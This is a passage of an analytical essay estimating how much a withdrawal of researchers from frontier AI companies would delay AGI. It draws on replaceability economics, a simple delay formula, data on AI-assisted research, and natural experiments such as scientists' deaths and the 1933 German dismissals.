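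DeepSeek had also made some of the progress toward R1 on its own. It published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. R1 is therefore partly a case of multiple discovery. If OpenAI's reasoning team had resigned at the start of 2024, DeepSeek would have had less reason to pursue the approach, and R1 might well have come later than January 2025. But since DeepSeek already had GRPO, a delay of several years seems unlikely.

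The 130-day gap may understate or overstate how long an advance takes to spread. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek may have been more than 130 days behind. But Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a well-equipped rival needed far less time than DeepSeek, whose delay came mostly from having fewer resources or from the work of finishing a product.

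R1 did not bring DeepSeek level with the closed models in every respect, and it still trailed them on WeirdML. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people did use the open models of summer 2026 for it. That is surely an exaggeration, but a model can come close to its rivals on test scores long before customers find it as useful.

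### Know-how that papers leave out

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people pass it on through practice and personal contact rather than in writing. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that no one had built a working laser from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one. Go-betweens who knew a lot about the laser but had never built one were no help, and some laboratories failed even with good contacts.

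The successful builders may have left out details without meaning to. In later work, Collins described an electrical lead that had to be short for the laser to fire. One scientist who had copied the design did not know this, and nobody had thought to tell him.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and found that design relied on judgment, which newcomers acquired by working beside experienced people and seeing how predictions compared with tests. They argued that if a generation passed without anyone designing or testing a weapon, much of this judgment would disappear, and later designers would need to reinvent part of the skill even though they had the documents.

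Early atomic bomb programmes offer some evidence that missing know-how slows the spread of a technology. Soviet scientists got detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb from spies but did not test a copy until 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to work on the American project, did not test a bomb until 1952. But both countries also had to build reactors and plants to make the plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay.

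If AI training depended on tacit knowledge to the same degree, the departure of experienced people could do lasting damage. Some evidence suggests that tacit knowledge does matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that companies have to find out what works even when they know what the leaders have done. Few people know how to keep a very large training run from failing, since few companies can afford such runs and the skill can't be practised on a small computer.

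However, AI know-how should be easier to recover than know-how about lasers or bombs. Code and weights can be copied exactly, whereas a copy of a laser can fail because an electrical lead is slightly too long. An AI team can also see from test scores whether a change has helped, often within days, while a weapons designer might wait years for a test. A team that lacks some trick can therefore often find it by trial and error if it has enough chips.

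So a lack of tacit knowledge probably delays a follower in AI by months and adds to its expenses, and rarely keeps it out altogether. The measured lags fit this view, but they come from a period when experienced people were plentiful and kept moving between companies, which is the kind of contact Collins found essential. Nobody has seen how fast AI would advance if most of those people stopped working on it at the same time.

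### Researchers who keep ideas to themselves

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects someone else to find any idea AGI really needs. This is the premise of Hinton's "normal excuse", but Byrnes takes it as a reason not to publish. He can keep developing an idea in private and discuss it freely once somebody else has made it public, so he loses little by waiting. He still publishes when he thinks that would do more good, and admits that he never knows whether he has judged correctly.

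One objection is that secrecy also keeps the idea from safety researchers. Others can't look for its dangers, correct its mistakes or design safeguards for systems that will use it. If it takes longer for someone else to find the idea, secrecy causes a longer delay, but safety researchers also go without the idea for longer.

Whether this loss is serious depends on what is holding AGI back. Byrnes's reasoning works well if, for example, AGI needs a certain idea and then two years of engineering. If the discoverer publishes the idea in 2027, AGI arrives in 2029, and safety researchers have two years to work with the idea. If the discoverer stays silent until someone else publishes it in 2030, AGI arrives in 2032. Safety researchers still get their two years, and the discoverer gets five.

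Suppose that AGI also has to wait for computers that won't exist until 2035. AGI then arrives in 2035 whether or not the discoverer publishes in 2027, but publishing gives safety researchers eight years with the idea instead of five. A discoverer will often find it hard to tell which situation applies, because that requires knowing what else AGI needs.

Sharing the idea privately with a few safety researchers would recover some of what is lost by withholding it, but it could leak. Physicists faced a similar choice over nuclear fission as war approached, and keeping their work secret required many people to agree. Frontier AI companies already keep their methods from the public, so an employee who wants to hold back an idea has to hide it from colleagues, who may be working on the same problem and may need only a few months to find it.

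## If researchers leave, how much work goes undone and how long is the delay?

In the Poisson model described earlier, cutting the discovery rate by a tenth makes the average wait for a discovery 11% longer. If a tenth of AI researchers left, AGI might be delayed by less than 11%. Companies would replace some of them, and those who stayed would each have more computing power, so progress might slow by much less than a tenth.

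A rough estimate of the delay requires working out how much research labour the field loses after companies have hired replacements, and then how much longer the remaining work takes with that much less labour. The inputs below are illustrative because good measurements are scarce. The calculation is mainly useful for finding out which assumptions make the delay long or short.

### How many leavers companies replace

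When researchers leave the field, the companies that compete for them have to offer more to fill the gaps. Higher pay draws some new people in, and it also leads companies to do without some posts. The balance depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which companies cut the number of researchers they employ when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing and able to do the work grows. For each person who leaves, employment falls by

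*d* / (*d* + *s*).

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers leave, the elasticity of demand (*d*) is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply (*s*) is 1. Pay has to rise by about 6.7% before supply and demand match again. At that pay, 67 new people enter the field and companies cut 33 posts, so the 10% withdrawal becomes a net loss of 3.3%.

If companies have a fixed number of posts and will pay whatever it takes to fill them, *d* is zero and they replace everyone who leaves. If the pool of people who can do the work is fixed, *s* is zero and they replace no one. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, considers the same problem in reverse, which is how many jobs are created when one more person joins a field. The number is about zero for British barristers, whose training places are limited, and less than half in banking, where people can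 easily move to other industries. It may be close to one in highly specialised work.

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that the direct effect of taking a job is typically near zero because someone else would otherwise fill it, and it used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd apologized for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He pointed out that an employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, and that the person who gets the offer is probably better than the runner-up. Replacement makes a worker's true effect smaller than it looks, but that effect can still be large.

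80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024) finds the replaceability argument fairly weak for AI, because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. It also says replaceability is too hard to model to be an important factor in most cases, but an effect that is hard to estimate can still be large.

Kuhn also argued in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. Paul Christiano, who later became known for his work on AI safety, replied in the comments that this uncertainty is no reason to assume that nobody who leaves is replaced. He thought the ordinary economic estimate should be the default. In the same discussion, Todd estimated that each new entrant adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs. The one-third in the example above is toward the lower end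 of that range.

Kuhn's better argument concerns companies that hire everyone who meets a certain standard. When someone leaves, such a company can't replace them with a qualified candidate it had turned away, because it hired them all. Christiano objected that companies lower the standard slightly when good people become scarce, so someone who would have just missed it gets hired.

### What pay and scarcity show

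Frontier companies seem to have very few candidates for their most demanding posts. A headhunter told the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining effort (*从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*). The Croatian outlet tportal's *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela* puts the number of people worldwide who can build the most advanced systems at perhaps a few hundred. Matt Ward, who runs recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, assumes that 50 people in the world can do a given job well and pursues those 50, according to 凤凰网's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). These figures are impressions, and some come from recruiters, who benefit when talent looks scarce.

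Pay is very high. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures reported in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. Meta's reported $100 million signing bonuses are less certain. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a co-founder of Anthropic both confirmed that Meta was making large offers, but that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a signing bonus of that size.

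High pay shows that companies value these researchers, but not that they are irreplaceable. To judge whether they can be replaced, we need to know how the numbers of posts and candidates respond to pay. Salaries are small next to what the companies spend on computers. 宁明亮Seerning compares a rumoured package of 8 million yuan for a new PhD with Tencent's capital spending of 52.8 billion yuan in a single quarter. A company with that budget will raise its offer a great deal before leaving an important post empty, so *d* is probably low. That makes replacement more likely, if higher pay attracts more candidates.

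Higher pay may take a year or two to add to the few hundred people who can lead a large training run, because people learn this skill mainly by taking part in such runs. It probably draws in other researchers sooner. 华尔街见闻 quotes a researcher at a large Chinese company who says baseline pay for an ordinary AI researcher there has risen in a year from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If a single boom had doubled pay and multiplied staff by two or three, *s*, the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay, would be between 1 and 1.6. The figures come from different countries and cover different kinds of staff, so they are only a hint that an *s* of about 1 is reasonable.

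A company that replaces a departing researcher may also just move the vacancy to another company. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, by 宁明亮Seerning's figures, so it replaced nearly all of them. But any new hires who came from other AI companies left vacancies there. Only people who come from outside AI research, or who would otherwise have left it, make up for a withdrawal. *s* should therefore be measured for the whole field, where it is lower than for a single company.

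Replacements may also be less productive than the people they replace, whatever their views on safety. If they are 80% as productive, the loss in the example rises from 3.3% to 4.7% of research labour. If the posts take six months to fill, the field is short by the full 10% until then.

### How long the remaining work takes

Suppose that AGI is 36 months away at the current pace, and that the speed of progress varies with research labour raised to some power *a*. A field that loses a fraction *f* of its labour then moves at (1 − *f*)ᵃ times its old speed. Work that would have taken *T* months takes

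*T* / (1 − *f*)ᵃ

months instead. If *a* is 1, halving the labour halves the speed. If *a* is 0.5, halving the labour reduces the speed by only 29%, and if *a* is 0, labour makes no difference at all.

With *a* at 0.5, losing 10% of research labour extends 36 months to 37.9, a delay of 1.9 months. If companies replace two-thirds of the leavers, the net loss is 3.3% and the delay is 0.6 months. If the leavers produced 30% of the field's output and nobody can replace them, the delay is 7.0 months. The table gives the delay in months for these cases and for two other values of *a*.

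| Who leaves | Labour lost | *a* = 0.33 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of researchers, two-thirds of them replaced | 3.3% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A tenth of researchers, none replaced | 10% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| People who produced 30% of output, none replaced | 30% | 4.5 | 7.0 | 15.4 |

The delay varies more than tenfold down a column and about threefold across a row. So who leaves, and whether anyone can take over their work, matters more than exactly how progress depends on labour. A tenth of the staff could easily produce 30% of the output if they included most of the people who know how to lead a large training run.

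For small losses the delay is roughly *a* × *f* × *T*. In a field of 5,000 equally able capabilities researchers, if one leaves for good and the net loss is a third of a person, AGI comes about 53 minutes later. If the person who leaves does the work of 50 average researchers and nobody can replace any of it, the delay is five and a half days. O'Callahan's view that his own effect was minimal but not zero seems about right on these numbers. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views on whether people worried about AI should take capabilities jobs, thinks the incentives for capabilities work far outweigh anything the organisation's readers would add to it.

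The formula assumes a constant workforce, but frontier companies have been growing very fast. If staff triple every year, a field that loses a tenth of its people returns to its old size in about five weeks, and stays about five weeks behind where it would have been. With *a* at 0.5, a 10% loss then causes a delay of 0.9 months instead of 1.9, and a 30% loss causes a delay of 3.2 months instead of 7.0. Such growth cannot last long, and people who arrive in a boom may be less skilled than those who left, so the true delays are probably between the two sets of estimates.

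### How large a share could leave

In online discussions of AI safety, some people estimate that more than ten times as many researchers work on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally able, and every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress would speed up by less than 10%. By the same reasoning, if AGI were otherwise 36 months away and *a* were 0.5, safety researchers would delay it by less than two months by staying out of capabilities work.

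Others reply that researchers are not interchangeable, so a company that replaces a skilled one with a new hire still slows down. Safety research can also be unusually useful for capabilities. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that many people regard it as a safety technique but that it has arguably sped up the whole field. If so, the number of safety researchers understates their effect on when AGI arrives.

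Either way, the estimate leaves out safety-minded people who work on capabilities, such as Coxon. The 1,300 signatures on the July letter suggest that employees with safety concerns are not rare, though some signers may not be researchers.

A delay of several years would require a very large withdrawal unless AGI is a long way off. One participant in these discussions made what he called a wild guess that losing 20% of researchers at the major companies might delay AGI by five years. With 36 months of work left and *a* at 0.5, losing 20% of the labour would delay it by only about four months. A five-year delay would require 86% to leave without replacement, or about 63% if *a* is 1. The guess is more plausible with 15 years of work left and *a* at 1, because losing 20% would then delay AGI by nearly four years.

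### Duplicated effort and scarce computers

The value of *a* depends on how researchers turn effort into progress. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in 1995 that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. In slightly simplified notation, the rate of improvement is proportional to

*L*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ,

where *L* is research labour and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The exponent *b* describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found it to be well below 1, so steady growth requires more and more researchers.

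The exponent *b* does not appear in the delay formula. If improvements get harder to find, AGI takes longer whoever works on it, so *T* is larger. But if the workforce would otherwise stay the same size, losing a tenth of it lengthens the work by the same percentage whatever the value of *b*.

The usual reason for putting *a* below 1 is duplicated effort. Two companies that keep their methods secret will often run the same failed experiment, or find the same improvement a few months apart. If one team resigns, the other still does the work. An expert in 80,000 Hours' collection similarly says that a project does less to speed up AGI if others are already doing something very similar. Since frontier companies now publish little, they probably duplicate more of each other's work than they did in 2017.

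Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers, colleagues can use the computing time of anyone who leaves.

A company's budget gives a rough estimate of *a*. If the company spends its money efficiently, the last dollar it spends on staff achieves as much as the last dollar on computers. Then a 1% increase in an input that takes up a third of the budget raises research effort by a third of a percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. This would put *a* at about 0.33, or lower after allowing for duplicated effort. However, the estimate covers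 training particular models rather than all research, and companies may misjudge what an extra researcher is worth to them.

A single value of *a* may also be misleading for large losses. Suppose a company has enough computers for 100 experiments a month and enough researchers to design 120. If 10% of the researchers leave, the rest can still design 108, and the company doesn't slow down. If 30% leave, the rest can design only 84, so the company runs 16% fewer experiments, and 36 months of work takes about 43. A withdrawal can therefore seem to have no effect until it passes a certain size.

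Real companies are less rigid than this, because researchers can design smaller experiments when computing power is scarce and larger ones when researchers are scarce. How far they can do so is unclear. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers said that doubling only the researchers would give 40% more progress, *a* would be about 0.5.

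Even a low value of *a* may overstate the delay to AGI, since companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth in computing power continued regardless of who left, losing 10% of researchers with *a* at 0.33 would delay AGI by about 0.5 months instead of 1.3. Departures would slow the growth only slightly, because although people like O'Callahan are needed to build better chips, most safety-minded leavers worked on models.

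### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the work that departing researchers would leave behind. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which have an interest in making their models look useful. According to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues report, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic engineers also estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR, the research organisation where Cunningham works, respondents reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

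OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that its researchers find AI much more useful than before, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make progress, and the share could still be small if it started out tiny. Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

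Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so it takes about three times the effort each year to keep efficiency tripling. For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points must therefore make research about three times as productive, a gain of about 15% per point.

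Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over those 16 points works out to 9% per point. Using METR's survey figures instead gives only 2 to 4%. They think the gain per point has been rising, so their estimate doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. During the period they measured, though, rapid progress still depended on adding people and computers, and a withdrawal would remove some of those people.

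Whether automation makes departing researchers matter less depends on what work they did. Suppose the 36 months to AGI consist of 18 months of deciding what to try and judging the results, and 18 months of running the experiments, with different people doing each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each part slows in proportion to the people it loses. If a tenth of either group leaves, AGI comes two months later.

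If AI makes carrying out experiments ten times faster but doesn't help with choosing or judging them, the work takes 19.8 months in total. Losing a tenth of the people who carry out experiments then delays it by only 0.2 months. Losing a tenth of those who choose and judge them still delays it by two months, which is now about 10% of the remaining time instead of 6%.

Many researchers do both kinds of work and also direct AI agents. When one leaves, the agents remain, and the company loses very little if a colleague can direct them equally well. If every colleague is already directing as many agents as they can usefully supervise, the company loses both the researcher's work and the use of the agents. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that AI is also getting better at choosing what to do next. If so, even the people who set direction may become easier to replace.

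People may still matter for some time after AI does most of the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a loop in which better AI makes further research more productive after a delay. In this model, AI can contribute heavily to its own improvement while people still play a substantial part, as long as the system evaluates and integrates the AI's contributions efficiently. If a few experienced people do most of the evaluating, their departure could slow the loop even though they write almost none of the code.

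### How much of a delay is later recovered

After a withdrawal, unused computing power or ideas, known as overhang, may let progress catch up quickly and make up some of the lost time. 80,000 Hours warns that if researchers slow down now while the world's stock of computers keeps growing, later progress could be faster and more dangerous. An expert in its collection describes a similar "spending overhang", in which companies that hold off on training large models now can increase their spending more sharply later.

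Suppose AGI is three years away and all work on algorithms stops for one year while companies keep adding computers at the usual rate. The field misses a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Once work resumes, algorithms and computers together take about five months to make up that gain, so the one-year stop delays AGI by about that long.

The researchers may also work faster when they return, because they will have more computers and a year's worth of easy improvements to find. Suppose that algorithms improve 50% faster until the field has caught up. A stoppage in the first of the three years then causes no delay, while one in the second year delays AGI by about two months and one in the third by about four. The 50% is a guess, but with any figure above zero, a late stoppage delays AGI more than an early one because less time remains to catch up.

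Overhang probably matters less when only a few people leave. If a tenth of researchers go, the rest can immediately use the computers they leave behind. The value of *a* already allows for this, so subtracting that recovery from the 1.9 months would count it twice. Overhang is more likely to matter if so many leave that the remaining staff cannot use all the computers.

A delay could also grow over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computers, which make the next models more capable. A company that falls behind schedule earns less and can buy fewer computers, which delays it further. This effect may be weak for now, because investors provide most of the money AI companies spend. It could quickly become strong if slower progress made those investors doubt that AGI was coming.

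Recovery may also reduce the benefit of any remaining delay. The expert who worries about spending overhang wants the world to have more time with models that are close to AGI, so that safety researchers can learn more from them and institutions can adapt. A delay followed by a rush would shorten that period. In the year-long stoppage example, computers and algorithms together would improve about 23-fold a year during the recovery, compared with 13- or 14-fold before.

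Another expert in 80,000 Hours' collection thinks the earlier years matter too, because some safety problems take a long time to solve however many people work on them. He imagines a problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, in a world that survives for only five years after AGI arrives. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those five years, but would need to have started ten years before AGI to solve the other half. In this example, a year before AGI is worth half a year after it. A withdrawal that delayed AGI by two months would therefore help with this problem as long as the rush that followed shortened the period after AGI by less than one month.

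## What happened in other sciences when researchers were suddenly lost?

Estimates of how long a withdrawal would delay AGI rest largely on guesses about who would replace the scientists who left and how well their colleagues would manage without them. Nobody can remove researchers from a field at random to test these guesses, but eminent scientists have died suddenly, and governments have dismissed scientists, driven them abroad or cut off their funding. Economists treat these events as natural experiments because their timing had little to do with how well the research was going.

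Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two similar groups changed when only one of them lost someone. Suppose the coauthors of a scientist who died publish 10% less in the years after the death than before it. Over the same years, the coauthors of a similar living scientist publish 2% less, perhaps because they are getting older. The estimated effect of the death is a loss of about 8%. The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way had the scientist lived.

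### Coauthors of scientists who died

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They traced 5,267 coauthors at American medical schools, about 47 per scientist, and matched nearly all of them with coauthors of living eminent scientists who had similar careers and publication records. They gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals to account for quality.

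After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8%. Part of the drop was papers they would have written with the star, but their output with other people also fell, by about 5%. On average, nine years had passed since a coauthor's last paper with the star, so interrupted projects cannot explain much of the loss. The loss became statistically clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of shrinking later. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that it takes time to use up a star's last ideas, and that a missing partner may not matter until the next grant application.

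A star might help other scientists through ideas or through influence over money and jobs. Coauthors of stars with ties to government funding panels did not lose more output than other coauthors, and neither did coauthors of the best-funded stars. Coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's did lose more than the rest, by more than a tenth. Weaker evidence suggests that coauthors of the most cited stars also had larger losses. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas, although the study could not test every kind of influence, such as speaking to a journal editor on a coauthor's behalf.

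If 47 coauthors each produce 5% less without the star, their combined loss is about what two or three of them normally produce. An estimate of delay that counts only the leaver's own work omits this loss. The omission matters most for someone like a leading pretraining researcher, whose ideas many colleagues use, and much less for an average member of staff. The study has no data on ordinary scientists, but losses were larger around the most cited stars, which suggests that losing an ordinary scientist would have a smaller effect.

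Inventors, many of whom work in companies, also produce less after losing a collaborator. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to follow inventors who had lost a co-inventor to an early death. Eight years later, the survivors' citation-weighted patents were 15% lower, and their earnings 4% lower, than expected without the death. The losses came mostly from close-knit teams, whose members had learned over time how to work with each other. A company that hires an equally skilled replacement does not immediately regain this experience.

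### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law removing political opponents and people it classed as non-Aryan from the civil service, which included German professors. The universities lost roughly one in seven of their physicists and chemists and nearly one in five of their mathematicians. Some departments lost several people and others lost none, so researchers can compare the two groups.

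Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, assembled data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found that those who stayed published no less after their department lost colleagues, even outstanding ones. But in a 2009 draft of the study, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced an average scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Collaboration also mattered more than proximity in the study of American deaths, where coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more output than those elsewhere.

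Doctoral students depended much more on the people around them. In an earlier study of mathematics students, *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger estimated that raising the quality of a department's faculty by one standard deviation (roughly how far a typical department is from the average) made a student 10 percentage points more likely to become a full professor. Waldinger attributes the contrast to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their university. If an AI company lost its most experienced people, its other senior staff might therefore carry on much as before while its new hires learned more slowly, and the damage would show up only when the company needed those hires to lead.

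Whole departments also suffered lasting damage. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that when a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and that the drop persisted in the long run. Losing star scientists did the most harm, partly because stars attract other good scientists.

German universities filled the posts of the scientists they lost, but the successors did not fully make up for the lost work. A department can decline in this way even if its remaining members are as productive as before. Suppose that one of ten scientists produced a fifth of a department's papers, and that the successor produces a quarter as many. If the other nine publish as much as before, the department publishes 15% less for as long as the successor holds the post.

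Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad, so science did not always lose the work that their departments lost. Similarly, if departures weakened one frontier AI company for years, the main effect might be that a close rival builds AGI instead.

### People compared with equipment

Waldinger's 2016 study also used the Allied bombing of German and Austrian universities in the Second World War to measure the effect of losing buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations in the short run, a quarter of the effect of losing 10% of its scientists. Departments recovered from the bombing in the long run. If AI research resembled German chemistry in the 1930s, progress would depend heavily on people, and the exponent *a*, which describes how progress responds to research labour, would be fairly high.

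A newer study, *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026), suggests that recovery depends on the kind of equipment. It covers about one hundred fires, malfunctions, crimes and natural disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America, and compares 244 heads of damaged laboratories with as many similar scientists at other institutions. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average and had not recovered even 20 years later.

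Almost all the lasting loss came from things scientists had made themselves. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002, one researcher said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again were less productive for at most two years. In older laboratories, scientists who lost specialised materials often changed their research topic and did recover, presumably because some of what they lost was already out of date.

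Computer chips are generic equipment in this sense, although a company may have to wait for them. An AI company's code, training data and records of failed experiments are more like the genetic strains, since nobody sells them. But they stay with the company when a researcher leaves, and colleagues can copy and use them. A resignation is therefore almost the reverse of a laboratory fire, because the company loses a person but keeps everything that person built. This should disrupt work less than the death of a biologist whose methods nobody else in the laboratory had mastered.

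### Outsiders who enter after a star dies

Studies of coauthors and departments cannot show whether people elsewhere took up the lost scientists' work. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin investigated this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by following topics instead of people. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths prevail mainly because their opponents die.

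"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent American life scientists, or "stars", who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. For each recent paper from a star's laboratory, it used a program at PubMed, an index of medical research, to find the articles closest in subject, and treated each set of articles as a subfield. These subfields were very small, averaging about 76 articles by the year of the death. The study compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. Its article counts leave out the star's own papers, so a fall cannot simply reflect the star no longer writing.

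After the star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so for every 100 papers before the death, their number would drop from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total rose by an estimated 5%. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change, but the subfields certainly did not collapse.

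The additional papers were also unusually influential. The table shows how the number of papers by non-collaborators changed, grouped by how often other scientists later cited the papers.

| Long-run citations, ranked among all papers of the same year | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
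| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Only the increases in the last three rows are statistically clear. Most of the new papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's main questions, but drew on more recent research and on ideas from outside it. The direction of research changed gradually, and Azoulay and his coauthors found no sign that the newcomers overturned what the star had established.

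Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they preferred not to compete with a dominant figure. One piece of evidence is that after the stars died, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more heavily cited half of the stars, but by only about 4% in the others. Few of the stars could have kept outsiders out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals.

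A star scientist's collaborators may be able to keep a field closed to outsiders after the star is gone. Among the more heavily cited stars, outsiders' papers increased by about 14% where the star had few or no collaborators on NIH panels, but did not increase where the star had more. The second estimate is very uncertain and the comparison shows only a correlation, but it suggests that how a departure affects a field's direction depends on who controls funding afterward.

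The newcomers' total output did not rise, so the papers they added to this subfield must have meant fewer papers on other subjects. Similarly, if a frontier company fills its vacancies with people from image recognition or robotics, work on language models may continue at its old speed while those areas slow down. Whether this delays AGI depends on which of these areas AGI requires.

### Scientists who arrived from abroad

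*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines what scientists who left Nazi Germany added to invention in the United States. It reports that roughly 133,000 Jewish émigrés had made that move by 1944, including about 2,400 academics. The study focuses on chemists, because patents are a good measure of invention in chemistry, and compares American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists.

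Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The émigrés may have been drawn to the United States because their fields were about to grow there anyway, so Moser and colleagues also based an estimate on the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not they later came to America. They again found a substantial increase. The growth came from new people whom the émigrés attracted to these fields, not from higher productivity among inventors already working in them.

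So a scientist can affect the direction of research by drawing others toward a subject, as well as by doing the work. This fits the decline of the German departments that lost the stars who had attracted good colleagues. In the American cases, newcomers arrived after a star died. That seems to conflict with the German pattern, but those stars had already spent decades publishing what they knew, whereas the émigrés brought knowledge that few Americans had. A famous scientist may attract people to a new subject but discourage them from entering an old one. For AI, this would mean that losing someone with an unusual approach early matters more than losing someone whose approach every company already uses.

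The 31% increase is relative to the comparison fields, so it may overstate what the United States gained. If the new inventors would otherwise have patented in those fields, some of the increase came from inventors switching from one kind of chemistry to another. The figure also doesn't measure what Germany lost.

Soviet mathematicians had a much less welcome effect on their American colleagues. More than 1,000 left after the Soviet Union collapsed, many for the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in relative isolation and specialised in different subjects. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) could therefore compare Americans whose subjects overlapped with the newcomers' strengths to those whose subjects did not.

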